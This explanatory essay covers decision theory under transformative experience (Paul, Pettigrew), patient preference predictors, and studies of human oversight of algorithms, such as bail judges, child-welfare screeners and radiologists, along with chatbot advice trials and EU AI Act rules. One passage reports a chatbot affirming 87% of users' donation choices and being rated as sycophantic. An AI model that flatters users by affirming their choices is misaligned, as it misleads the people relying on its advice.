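The best-known argument that more data would not settle some life decisions comes from the philosopher L. A. Paul. Her paper *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015) applies it to the choice to have a first child, and her book *Transformative Experience* (2014) applies it to others, such as choosing a career or getting a cochlear implant.

Paul starts from standard decision theory, in which a person gives each possible outcome a value and a probability, and picks the option with the highest average value. Rough estimates are good enough. Her argument then has four premises:

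1. People usually decide whether to have a child by considering what it would be like for them.
2. Nobody can know what it is like to have a child of their own before having one.
3. A person who does not know what an experience is like cannot rationally give it a value, even an approximate one.
4. Without that value, the person cannot work out which option is better.

The philosopher L. A. Paul concludes that nobody can rationally choose whether to have a child based on what they think it would be like.

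The second premise draws on a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a brilliant neuroscientist who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room and knows all the science of colour. When she leaves and sees something red, she still learns what seeing red is like. Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative, because a person learns something from it that they could not have learned without it. A first taste of Vegemite is epistemically transformative too. But for most people, having a child is also personally transformative, meaning that it changes what they care about most. A parent may come to care less about a career, and can't tell in advance whether that will happen.

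Paul's conclusion still allows a couple who want an heir, or more help on the farm, to choose rationally whether to have a child. Paul does not think it is wrong to have children or not to have them.

In her view, decision rules for extreme uncertainty do not help. One such rule is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Someone who has only ever eaten marmalade can't apply it to Vegemite, because they don't know how bad the worst Vegemite would taste.

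### Which premise is weakest?

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, point out that Paul's argument applies to much more than parenthood. If Mary thinks there is even a slight chance that a first date will lead to children, she has to put a value on having children before she can decide whether to go. Almost every decision has some chance of leading to a new experience, so the argument would make almost every decision impossible to reason about. Paul has since concentrated on high-stakes choices. That is sensible, but it doesn't explain why the same ignorance does no harm when the stakes are low.

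Other critics dispute the second premise. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman argues that caring for a much younger sibling gives someone some evidence of what parenthood is like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Transformative Experience*, Paul replies that such a person may already have had the transformative experience, so parenthood would not transform them in that way. This reply keeps the premise but makes it depend on the person's history. The nurse's years of looking after patients have probably taught her a lot about broken nights but less about being responsible for her own father.

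The third premise seems the weakest. Dougherty and colleagues distinguish between knowing what an experience is like and knowing how good or bad it would be. They have never been tortured, but they know enough to refuse an offer of a couple of dollars to undergo it. In another example, a funfair has a Mystery Closet that gives people a very rare experience. Thousands have tried it, and all of them valued it greatly. Mary hasn't tried it and has no idea what happens inside, but she has excellent evidence that she would value it too.

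Reports are only one source of such evidence. Observation is another, since anyone can see that a dog chasing a gull along a beach is enjoying itself without knowing what it is like to be a dog. People can also judge from similar experiences. Someone who hates anchovies and soy sauce will probably dislike Vegemite, and a childless kindergarten teacher who loves watching children develop has some reason to expect to enjoy parenthood.

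Paul agrees that it would be rational to rely on reports about the Mystery Closet, but objects that people's reports of life-changing experiences vary widely. She also considers a perfect physical duplicate of you who has a child first. The duplicate probably couldn't convey what having a child was like, but could tell you what value to give it, and you could then decide in the ordinary way. Paul dismisses this as science fiction, but it suggests that the obstacle is a shortage of reports from people enough like you, which more data could reduce.

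### What other parents' reports can show

In a 2018 draft of *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a book published the following year, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew turns reports into a calculation. Pettigrew, who had spent years deciding whether to adopt a child, suggests treating the value of parenthood as another uncertain fact. In his simplified example, parents fall into three groups.

| How parents value being a parent | Share of parents | Contribution to the average |
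|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 60% | 1.8 |
| −12 | 30% | −3.6 |

The average is −0.8. If staying childless is worth 0, he should not adopt, even though 70% of parents are better off on this scale. He can calculate this without knowing what parenthood is like.

But if only 20% of parents were in the unhappy group and 70% in the middle one, the average would be 0.7 and he should adopt. The percentages for adoptive parents, or for parents with as much family support as he has, could easily differ that much from those for all parents. The philosopher Sarah Moss uses this to defend a version of Paul's conclusion. In her view, a probability can justify a choice only if the person knows it, and people don't know it if they can't rule out belonging to a subgroup with a different rate.

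Moss's standard seems too strict, because hardly any estimate used in a life decision would meet it. As with the nurse's chance of finding work, the choice of group matters only if it would change the decision.

The actual evidence on parenthood is more mixed than in the example. Paul cites American surveys in which no group of parents reported higher emotional well-being than people without children. Paul also cites a study in which fathers were more satisfied with life but mothers were not. Like the comparison of movers with stayers, these surveys don't show who would be better off with children, and even a trial like Levitt's would give only an average effect.

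Paul also has an objection that would apply even to very good statistics. She imagines Sally, who has always believed that a child would make her happy but decides against having one purely because the figures show that parents are less happy. Paul finds this bizarre. In her 2014 book, she warns that people who set aside their own perspective in this way would face a future "determined by Big Data", and she thinks their choices would no longer be authentic.

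Dougherty and colleagues see nothing bizarre in it, because Sally still wants a life that satisfies her and has only changed her mind about how to get it. Pettigrew similarly replies that he consults other parents because their answers are evidence about his own values, whereas someone who copies society's view on a moral question isn't finding out what they think is right.

The critics have the stronger argument, but Paul's example does show a flaw in crude uses of surveys. An average over all parents ignores Sally's lifelong wish for a child, which is itself evidence about how she would find parenthood. She would learn more from parents who had felt as she does before they had children. Stated intentions improved predictions of births in the Dutch study, and earlier wishes might improve predictions of satisfaction too. Paul doubts that this would be enough, because deciding which group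 you would end up in takes self-knowledge that you don't yet have. How much improved surveys could help is an open question. A blogger who first discussed the argument in 2013 still maintains in *My thoughts on L. A. Paul’s “Transformative Experience”* (2025) that people can decide rationally whether to try for a child.

### Choosing for someone who will change

Even if the statistics were perfect and the nurse knew exactly how she would feel after two years of caring, she would still have to decide how much those feelings should count now, because what she wants might have changed by then.

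One of Pettigrew's examples is Aneri, who is choosing between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. The conservation job gives her more freedom to direct her own work and suits her present values. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, and if she joins the police she will probably come to care more about conformity. Police work would then suit her new values slightly better than conservation work suits her present ones.

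Pettigrew proposes that she treat her past, present and future selves as members of a group and take a weighted average of how much each values an outcome:

value of an outcome = (weight of past self × its value to her then) + (weight of present self × its value to her now) + (weight of future self × its value to her later)

The weights add up to 1. Her probabilities don't need to be averaged, because her current ones should already reflect everything she knows. Leaving out her past self, we can use invented scores to show how much depends on the weights.

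| | Value to Aneri now | Value to Aneri later, if she takes the job |
|---|---|---|
| Police | 40 | 75 |
| Conservation | 70 | 70 |

If Aneri's present and future selves get equal weight, the police job scores 57.5 and conservation 70. If her future self gets 90% of the weight, the police job scores higher, at 71.5. The ranking changes when that weight passes about 86%. Aneri could argue for a high weight because she will be her future self for most of her career, or for a lower one because her present self has to choose. Data on thousands of police recruits could improve the estimate of 75 for her future self in the police job, but wouldn't show which weight is right.

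In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), a summary for general readers, Pettigrew compares the problem of weighting past and future selves to a duty towards other people. Future selves deserve some weight because the decision affects them, and past selves may deserve some if they made sacrifices that benefit the present self. This leaves a lot of latitude, and Pettigrew does not claim to derive one correct set of weights, so two people with identical prospects could rationally choose differently.

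Paul objected in 2022 that this treats a person's future selves like strangers. She also questioned whether scores from different selves are comparable. If police training made Aneri more generous with high marks, her later 75 might be equivalent to a 65 now, and then no weighting would favour joining the police. Pettigrew has a method for matching the scales, but whether any such comparison succeeds is still disputed.

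Asking whether a person will be glad afterwards does not solve the problem. Pettigrew describes Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that she would consider the book a failure and wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her current standards, know that the book would have met them, and wish she had written it. A perfect forecast would show that she will regret either choice.

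Some people judge a nudge, a way of presenting options that steers people towards one of them, by whether those it steered approve afterwards. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein worried that people may approve only because the nudge changed their values, and Pettigrew has looked for a better test. A developer who asked users a year later whether they were glad they had followed a chatbot's advice would face the same problem. High scores could mean that the advice suited people or that they had adapted to what it led them to do.

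### When neither option is better

The nurse might also know exactly how each path would go and how she would feel, and still find that neither is better. Suppose she would be equally content in either city, with a career she is proud of in one and time with her father in the other. The hospital then offers her slightly better pay to stay, which makes staying a little better than it was. If the two paths had been exactly equal, staying would now be the better choice, but she may well feel that the raise doesn't settle the choice.

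Philosophers disagree about what her reaction shows. Ruth Chang holds that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal, a relation she calls parity. Others reply that one option is better but the nurse doesn't know which, or that "better" is vague, like "tall", so there is no definite answer in a case this close to the borderline.

| View | What is true of her two options | What a recommender with perfect data should do |
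|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better, or they are exactly equal | Name the better one, or report a tie that any small raise would break |
| Vagueness | It is indefinite whether one is better | Report that the question has no definite answer, and show which ways of making "better" precise favour each option |
| Parity | Neither is better and they are not equal | Say so, and leave the choice to her |

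Ignorance is probably the right explanation in many real cases, because people seldom know much about either path. However, it does not easily explain why the raise doesn't settle the choice. If the nurse's best estimates of the two paths were exactly level, even a small raise should tip the balance. But her estimates may not be that precise. Dougherty and colleagues describe a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste from a bag, and ask how likely the next item is to be toothpaste. Some philosophers think the evidence there supports only a range of probabilities. If the nurse likewise has only a range for how good each path would be, the two ranges can still overlap after a small raise. Better data would narrow the ranges. If she still hesitated with perfect data, that would be evidence for vagueness or parity.

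Dougherty and colleagues accept that the choice between having children and pursuing other projects may involve preferences that no precise scores can capture. They add that this does not depend on the experience being new, since people can be torn in the same way between two things they have already done. Such cases challenge standard decision theory, which assumes that for any two outcomes a person either prefers one or is indifferent.

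A recommender that gives each option a single score cannot represent parity, where two options are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. One score is always higher than, lower than or equal to another. The system will rank an option scored 71.2 above one scored 71.1, and more data will only make the scores more precise.

### Predicting what someone would want when they cannot say

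The nurse can be asked, but her father may not always be able to answer. Suppose a stroke leaves him unable to communicate, and doctors want to know whether he would accept a feeding tube. Doctors usually ask relatives what the patient would have chosen, but relatives can be wrong. Bioethicists have discussed an alternative called a patient preference predictor, which would estimate his choice from the choices of people like him, such as men of his age with the same illness. A personalised version would also learn from his emails, messages and recorded remarks, and might answer questions in his place.

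Both versions guess at one person's values from other people's data or past words, so the difficulties in Paul's and Pettigrew's debate apply here too. It is easy to mistake accuracy about a group for accuracy about him. In a group of 100 patients, for example, 70 might refuse the tube and 30 might accept it.

| Model | Share it says would refuse | Patients it gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Says "refuse" for everyone | 100% | 70 |
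| Picks 70 patients at random to refuse | 70% | About 58 |
| Knows each patient | 70% | 100 |

The random model reproduces the group's answers exactly but predicts individuals' answers less well than a model that ignores all differences between them. A simulation that matches an opinion poll could still be poor at imitating individual voters. For the father, the relevant test compares predictions with what individual patients said for themselves, and then with what their relatives guessed about the same patients.

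Paul's worry about authenticity has less force here, because nobody can now make the decision from the father's point of view, and his daughter would also be guessing. Pettigrew's defence of statistics as evidence about a person's own values fits this case quite well, provided the model is designed to predict what the father wants, not what would be best for him or cheapest for the hospital.

Even if the model is accurate, an objection from autonomy remains, because respecting someone's choices involves more than producing the result they would have chosen. If a model had correctly predicted that the nurse would resign, her employer still couldn't have ended her contract for that reason. An unconscious patient can't choose, but he may have cared a great deal about who would choose for him. Some fathers would want a daughter to decide even if she guessed their wishes wrong more often than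 a program, and others would be relieved to spare her the decision. A preference predictor can be useful in the second case but should carry little weight in the first.

Another weakness of the personalised version is that someone has to choose which messages it learns from. If the brother uploads only the angry emails their father wrote after a friend's long illness, the model may predict with high confidence that their father would refuse treatment, with no way to check what the brother left out.

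The father's preferences may also have changed. He wrote his messages while he was healthy, and living with an illness can change what people want, including whether they want life-sustaining treatment. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian aristocrat who asks his wife to treat him as no longer existing if he ever loses his socialist ideals. A father who says at 60 that he would rather die than depend on others is making a similar request, and at 80 he may be dependent and content. A model trained on his old messages would reflect what he wanted at 60. The decision depends on weights, as Aneri's did, but here somebody else would have to set them.

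The nurse could deal with some of this while her father can still talk. She could ask him which treatments he would refuse, whether he would want his old messages used, and whose word should count if the messages conflicted with his behaviour on the ward.

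## Does human oversight supply what the data lack?

Institutions that use predictive models usually leave the final decision to a person, partly because that person may know something the records omit. The standard example comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who gave it in 1954. A statistical rule predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema, but an observer who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the rule.

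A broken leg is unusually good private information because anyone can confirm it and it nearly settles the question. According to the encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl*, Meehl argued that mental health professionals rarely, if ever, know facts clear enough to justify disregarding a valid statistical prediction.

By 1954 about 20 studies had compared experts' judgement with statistical rules, and Meehl concluded that they strongly favoured the rules, according to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005). Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quote a later preface in which Meehl cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) published by Grove and colleagues in 2000. It covered 136 studies of many kinds of prediction. At most 5% of them favoured the clinicians, and in the rest the rule did as well or better.

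Those studies compared an expert working alone with a rule working alone. Under oversight, the expert sees the rule's answer and decides whether to change it. Someone who predicts worse than the rule overall could still improve on it by changing its answer only in the few cases where they know about a broken leg.

### How often does an override have to be right?

Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases and a reviewer reverses 20 of its answers. Each reversal of a wrong answer raises the number of correct answers by one, and each reversal of a right answer lowers it by one.

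| Wrong answers among the 20 reversed | Right answers after the review |
|---|---|
| 12 | 80 + 12 − 8 = 84 |
| 10 | 80 + 10 − 10 = 80 |
| 8 | 80 + 8 − 12 = 76 |
| 4 | 80 + 4 − 16 = 68 |

The reviewer helps only if more than half of the reversals are correct. That is hard because the model is wrong in only 20% of cases. A reviewer who picked 20 cases at random would typically find 4 wrong answers, as in the last row.

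The more accurate a model is, the fewer errors a reviewer can correct. If the model is right in 95 of 100 cases, a reviewer who reverses 20 answers will end up with at most 85 right, even if those 20 include all five errors.

The same reasoning shows how strong private information must be to reverse the rule's prediction. If the rule gives the man an 80% chance of going to the cinema, or odds of 4 to 1, a fact about him justifies the opposite prediction only if it is more than four times as common among similar men who stay at home as among those who go. A broken leg might be 50 times as common, which would cut his chance of going to about 7%. Looking tired might be one and a half times as common, which would lower it only to 73%, so the observer should still expect him to go.

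The 50% threshold assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If dismissing a report about a child in danger is nine times as bad as investigating a safe family, a call worker should investigate whenever the risk is above 10%. Most of those investigations will find nothing, and a researcher who counted only correct decisions would score the worker badly.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

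*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measures how judges' overrides of an algorithm affect bail decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. Judges there see a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain the defendant before trial, and they often overrule recommendations of both kinds. These overrides are hard to evaluate because of selective labels: nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. The researchers used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges to estimate the missing outcomes.

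They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who releases 70% of defendants, they estimated how many people would have missed court or been arrested again if the court had released the 70% with the lowest scores. Because the release rates match, a judge can do worse than the algorithm only by choosing less well whom to release, not by being more lenient.

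On average, overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The better judges resembled the others in demographics, political affiliation and years of experience, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The two groups also used the information in the file in much the same way. To test whether they differed in their use of information from outside the file, Angelova and colleagues trained a second algorithm to predict each group's release decisions from the file alone. The better judges outperformed the algorithm that imitated them, so they seem to have added something useful that was not in the file. The other judges did worse than the algorithm that imitated them, which suggests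 that whatever they added was mostly noise.

In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the others said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also relied too much on an out-of-state address, which predicts little. After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable effect on misconduct.

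This evidence about private information is indirect. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, also notes that the sample was only 62 judges, so the top tenth is about six people. But the average result is strong evidence against the assumption that a judge's discretion fills the gaps in the data, because the judges had private information and most used it badly. The review describes a similar pattern in a 2019 laboratory study by Green and Chen, where people who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted better than people who did not, but worse than the algorithm.

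Some departures from a score are better justified. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analysed preliminary data from the first randomised trial of giving judges the Public Safety Assessment, and its results suggest that the tool's recommendations may be harsher than necessary. In Virginia, according to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), judges spared young people some longer sentences by departing from a risk tool's recommendations. In Kentucky, however, the same paper reports that judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Racial disparities in release grew, and the tool did not increase releases overall.

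Judges may also follow a score for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommendations for leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright thinks this may be because a recommendation reduces a judge's liability if the decision turns out badly. A judge who fears blame for overruling a score might follow it even when they know a decisive fact that the score leaves out.

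*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives the usual reasons for letting judges overrule a score, which are errors in the data and unusual facts about a case. It also describes a 2001 British study in which simple decision trees accurately modeled judges' bail decisions using only a few cues. Judges who rely on a few cues probably use little of what they could learn about an unusual defendant.

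### Call workers who saw the wrong score

Human review is more often justified by errors in the data, and a fault in the Allegheny Family Screening Tool gave researchers a rare chance to test that justification. For some time after its launch in August 2016, the tool calculated some of its inputs wrongly, often as zero, so call workers sometimes saw a different score from the one the model should have produced. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the two scores for 11,802 reports of suspected neglect or abuse in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*.

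A report was flagged if its score for the risk of removal was 18 or higher, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss it. Workers investigated 66% of flagged reports, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. They did better when scores were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest.

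The visits that followed suggest they were right to do so. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families with scores in that range. The workers also took the tool into account. After it came in, they investigated more of the high-scoring reports and fewer of the low-scoring ones, and the share of investigations that led to a new case rose from 18% to 21%.

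De-Arteaga and colleagues place the workers' behavior between automation bias, in which people follow a system despite evidence that it is wrong, and algorithm aversion, in which people disregard a useful system after seeing it make mistakes. They think the workers avoided both failures because they could still see the original records, knew what the caller had said, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The researchers do not know whether workers who have always used the tool would do as well.

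These results look much better than those for the judges, but the two studies measured different things. Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges improved on a working algorithm, while De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether workers noticed a broken one, mainly by comparing their decisions with the score the tool should have shown. Nobody compared the workers with the corrected tool working alone. Much of the information the workers added was already in the county's systems, but the tool had failed to read it. The study is therefore good evidence that people can catch errors in recorded data, but weaker evidence that they can supply facts nobody recorded. Even with workers reviewing the scores, most families the tool had flagged by mistake were investigated.

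### Radiologists who know the patient's history

Doctors often have facts that an image-reading program lacks. In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), radiologists read cases with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without contextual information such as the patient's history. The contextual information improved their performance, but on average the AI's predictions did not.

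The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they wrongly treated those predictions as independent of their own information. The second mistake can lead them to count the same evidence twice. Suppose that half of the patients have pneumonia, and that a certain shadow on the X-ray is three times as common in them as in the others. The shadow then raises the chance of pneumonia to 75%. If the AI reports 75% because of the shadow, and the radiologist has also seen it, the chance is still 75%. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice gets odds of 9 to 1, or 90%.

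The AI has seen the image but not the patient's history. A radiologist who knew how much of their opinion came from each could add only the part based on the history to the AI's estimate, but this is hard to do in one's head. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless someone can correct the mistakes radiologists make in using the AI's predictions, it is usually better to give each case to either the radiologist or the AI than to have a radiologist review the AI's prediction.

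### What hundreds of experiments show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with AI that was not generative. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled experiments from 420 papers on generative AI.

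They measure differences with Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.5 means the average performer in the better group outscores about 69% of the other group.

| People working with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever was better alone, people or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

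AI therefore helped people on average, but people with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. In the 2024 analysis, the result depended heavily on which that was. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks:

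| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In the bird task, people corrected 17 more errors per 100 cases than they introduced, but in the hotel review task they introduced 4 more than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. That fits the override rule, because someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one will have trouble finding the AI's errors.

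The 2026 figures warrant some caution. AI agents searched for the papers, screened them and extracted the results, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included results for AI alone. The experiments also varied widely, so the average is a poor guide to any one use. Still, the two analyses agree despite covering almost entirely different studies.

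In both the hotel and the bird experiments, people had only the same review or photograph as the AI. The averages may therefore understate what people can add when they know a relevant fact that the AI lacks, such as a broken leg. The judges and radiologists did have extra information, but it was not enough.

Better AI may not help a reviewer stay alert. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua found that recruiters who worked with a lower-quality AI learned to interact with it better and improved their performance, with experienced recruiters accounting for most of these gains. He concludes that people and AI together may sometimes perform best when the AI is weaker.

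Dividing the work between people and AI looks more promising than having people review every decision. In the 2026 analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, though the researchers warn that this association may have other causes. For example, a bail court could use the score for the facts in the file and ask the judge only whether a listed kind of fact, such as a new place in a treatment programme, is missing from it. The court could then track the outcomes when judges override the score for that reason. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single oversight policy is right for every setting, because its effect depends on how well the people in charge predict. Legally requiring a human to review each decision doesn't mean the reviewer is one of the 10%, and it can make a weak tool look safer than it is.

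### When the only overseer is the person asking

Nobody reviews a chatbot's advice to the nurse before she reads it, so only she can reject it. In a trial for the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau and colleagues looked at how often people follow such advice. They randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about either a personal matter (their health, career or relationships) or, as a control, their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the first group reported having followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

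People were not much more selective when more was at stake. More than 60% reported following advice that a language model had rated as high-stakes, as did 62% of those with the most severe problems. Giving the chatbot details about the person slightly raised the share who reported following its advice, from 73.6% to 77.7%.

Discussing a personal problem brought no lasting gain in well-being over discussing hobbies. People who followed the advice felt better at the follow-up than people who did not, but the same was true in the hobby group, so the advice itself may not have been the cause. People who are ready to change something may be more likely both to follow advice and to start feeling better.

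The trial tested one conversation with an older model, and most participants brought fairly low-stakes problems. The researchers also filtered out potentially harmful messages, which made up 0.09% of the total. The most important limitation is that the 75.6% figure is self-reported and does not measure how much the chatbot changed what people did. If 60 of 100 users already intended to do what the chatbot recommended, 75 could truthfully say they had followed its advice even though it changed the plans of only 15.

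Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured behaviour directly in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Participants decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, and the researchers would carry out any winner's decision. Before deciding, some discussed the split with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Another participant | No advice |
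|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |
| Advisers who affirmed the person's choice | 87% | 47% | – |

The differences in donations were not statistically significant. The margins of error were about £4 either way, so the advice could still have had a modest effect. Participants nevertheless rated the chatbot as much more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, even though they also rated it as more sycophantic. The human advisers rarely pushed back either, and challenged the person's choice outright in only 3% of conversations.

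The chatbot seems to have adjusted to the person it was advising. When the researchers asked the same model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity 20 times out of 20. In conversation, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. The amount people had in mind beforehand strongly predicted what they finally gave.

The results of this experiment and the UK trial are compatible. People may often report following a chatbot's advice because it is close to what they already wanted. In that case the user's own judgement decides the outcome, but nobody has checked that judgement. Participants also already had the facts they needed for the donation task. Advice about a drug or a pension could change behaviour more, because the person knows less about the subject and would also find it harder to tell when to reject the advice.

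Repeated use may make users less critical. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. Over that time, they rated it as more competent and more useful and became more willing to take its advice. The changes were small, and the study did not measure whether the advice improved. In two of the three groups, people also became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. This did not happen in the group whose chatbot had their answers to a survey about themselves. Every group used a chatbot, so the study cannot show whether the decline would have happened anyway.

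If that decline is real, it matters because friends are the main outside check on a chatbot's advice, and they may know the other people involved.

A developer could instead pay experts to review the replies. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, tested something close to this with posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline. Raters with experience of giving advice ranked the chatbots' replies above the most popular human ones, without knowing the source of each. Revising replies using such raters' suggestions made them less sycophantic, but raters did not consistently prefer the revised versions. A company that judged its reviewers by users' ratings might therefore see little reason to keep them. The reviewers would also have only the user's message to work from, so they could improve the tone and reasoning but not add a missing fact.

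### What each overseer knows

| Overseer | What they may know that the system does not | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Bail judge | The defendant's mental health, addiction and money problems | Most judges also give weight to facts that predict little |
| Child welfare call worker | What the caller said, and what the original records show | A fact that nobody reported is missing for the worker too |
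| Radiologist | The patient's history | Counting the evidence in the image twice |
| Person asking a chatbot | Savings, family, plans and wishes | Not knowing which of these the advice depends on |

The person asking has by far the most private information, but is in some ways the worst placed to use it. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, people left out symptoms that mattered, then did little better than chance when choosing among the conditions the chatbot suggested. The nurse will also make her decision only once, so researchers can't score her record as they can that of a judge who makes thousands of decisions.

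The nurse may still have good reasons to reject the advice, either because her priorities differ from those the chatbot assumed or because she thinks its predictions are wrong. Angelova and colleagues made a similar distinction between judges who wanted to release more people and judges who thought the algorithm was wrong about who was risky. If the nurse rejects advice to stay because she cares more about time with her father than the chatbot assumed, she does not need a record of accurate predictions, because the chatbot has no better source than her for what she values now.

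If she rejects the advice because she expects to find work quickly, she is making a prediction, and the override rule applies. Suppose that 70% of nurses like her take more than three months. She should expect to find work sooner only if she knows something that is more than about two and a third times as common among the nurses who do as among those who don't. A signed offer from a hospital in her father's city easily meets that standard. A feeling that something will turn up probably does not, since many of the nurses who waited longer must have had it too.

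## What do laws and developers' rules require?

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets rules for the data behind automated decisions and for the people who oversee them. Its strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Some of these duties fall on the provider, usually the company that developed the system, and others on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. When a bank buys a credit-scoring model, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

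A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or because its purpose is listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*. The listed purposes include scoring creditworthiness, filtering job applications, assessing eligibility for public benefits, pricing life and health insurance, and helping the police estimate whether someone will reoffend. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the list as exhaustive.

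A tool like Allegheny's would be hard to place on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Screening a report of neglect does not decide who is eligible for a benefit, and the entry on people at risk of becoming crime victims covers only tools for law enforcement. A European county could perhaps use such a tool without having to meet any of the duties below.

### When the duties start

The duties for listed systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*), changed the dates. The law firm CMS reports that the EU extended the timeline because standards and guidance were delayed and national authorities were slow to be set up.

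| High-risk systems | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Some older systems may never have to comply. According to the draft guidelines, the duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private lender might therefore keep using an old scoring model indefinitely if it doesn't significantly change the design.

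### Representative and complete data

*Article 10*, in the Commission's online version with the 2026 amendments, requires the data for training and testing a high-risk system to be relevant to its purpose and "sufficiently representative". The data must also be as complete and free of errors as possible for that purpose, and suit the place and setting where the deployer will use the system.

This requirement mainly addresses the problem of people missing from the data. A provider selling something like the Public Safety Assessment in Europe would have to ask whether data from 1.5 million cases elsewhere suited a town with little violent crime. It is less clear what "sufficiently" requires. Suppose one in ten of a lender's applicants is a recent immigrant, and its data include 500 past borrowers, 50 of them recent immigrants. The proportions match, but if 10 of the 50 failed to repay, the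 true rate for that group could be anywhere from about 9% to 31%. The lender would need several hundred recent immigrants to narrow the range to a few points either way, far more than a proportional sample of 500 would include.

Article 10 also applies, less directly, to missing outcomes. Providers must state their assumptions about what the data measure, so a county would have to defend using a judge's order as a stand-in for harm. Providers must also look for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as when a lender learns about repayment only from people it approved. Article 10 does not require the lender to approve a few applicants at random to learn whether people it normally rejects would repay, or to estimate what would happen to someone under each option.

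This standard does little about missing facts. Providers must identify gaps in the data that would prevent compliance, but the data only has to be complete for the system's general purpose. A data set can therefore meet the standard and still lack the fact that sets an applicant apart. Even with more than 15,000 features, predictions based on the American family study's data were poor for most outcomes.

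### Overseers and explanations

*Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Under *Article 26*, deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and ensure that any input data they control are relevant and representative.

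These duties could help fill in missing facts, because an overseer who knows about a broken leg has the power to act on it. But the articles do not require anyone to show that overrides improve decisions, and most of the bail judges' overrides made decisions worse. Article 14 also warns overseers about relying on a system too much but not about relying on it too little, which was the mistake of the judges who overruled a useful score and the radiologists who gave the AI's predictions too little weight.

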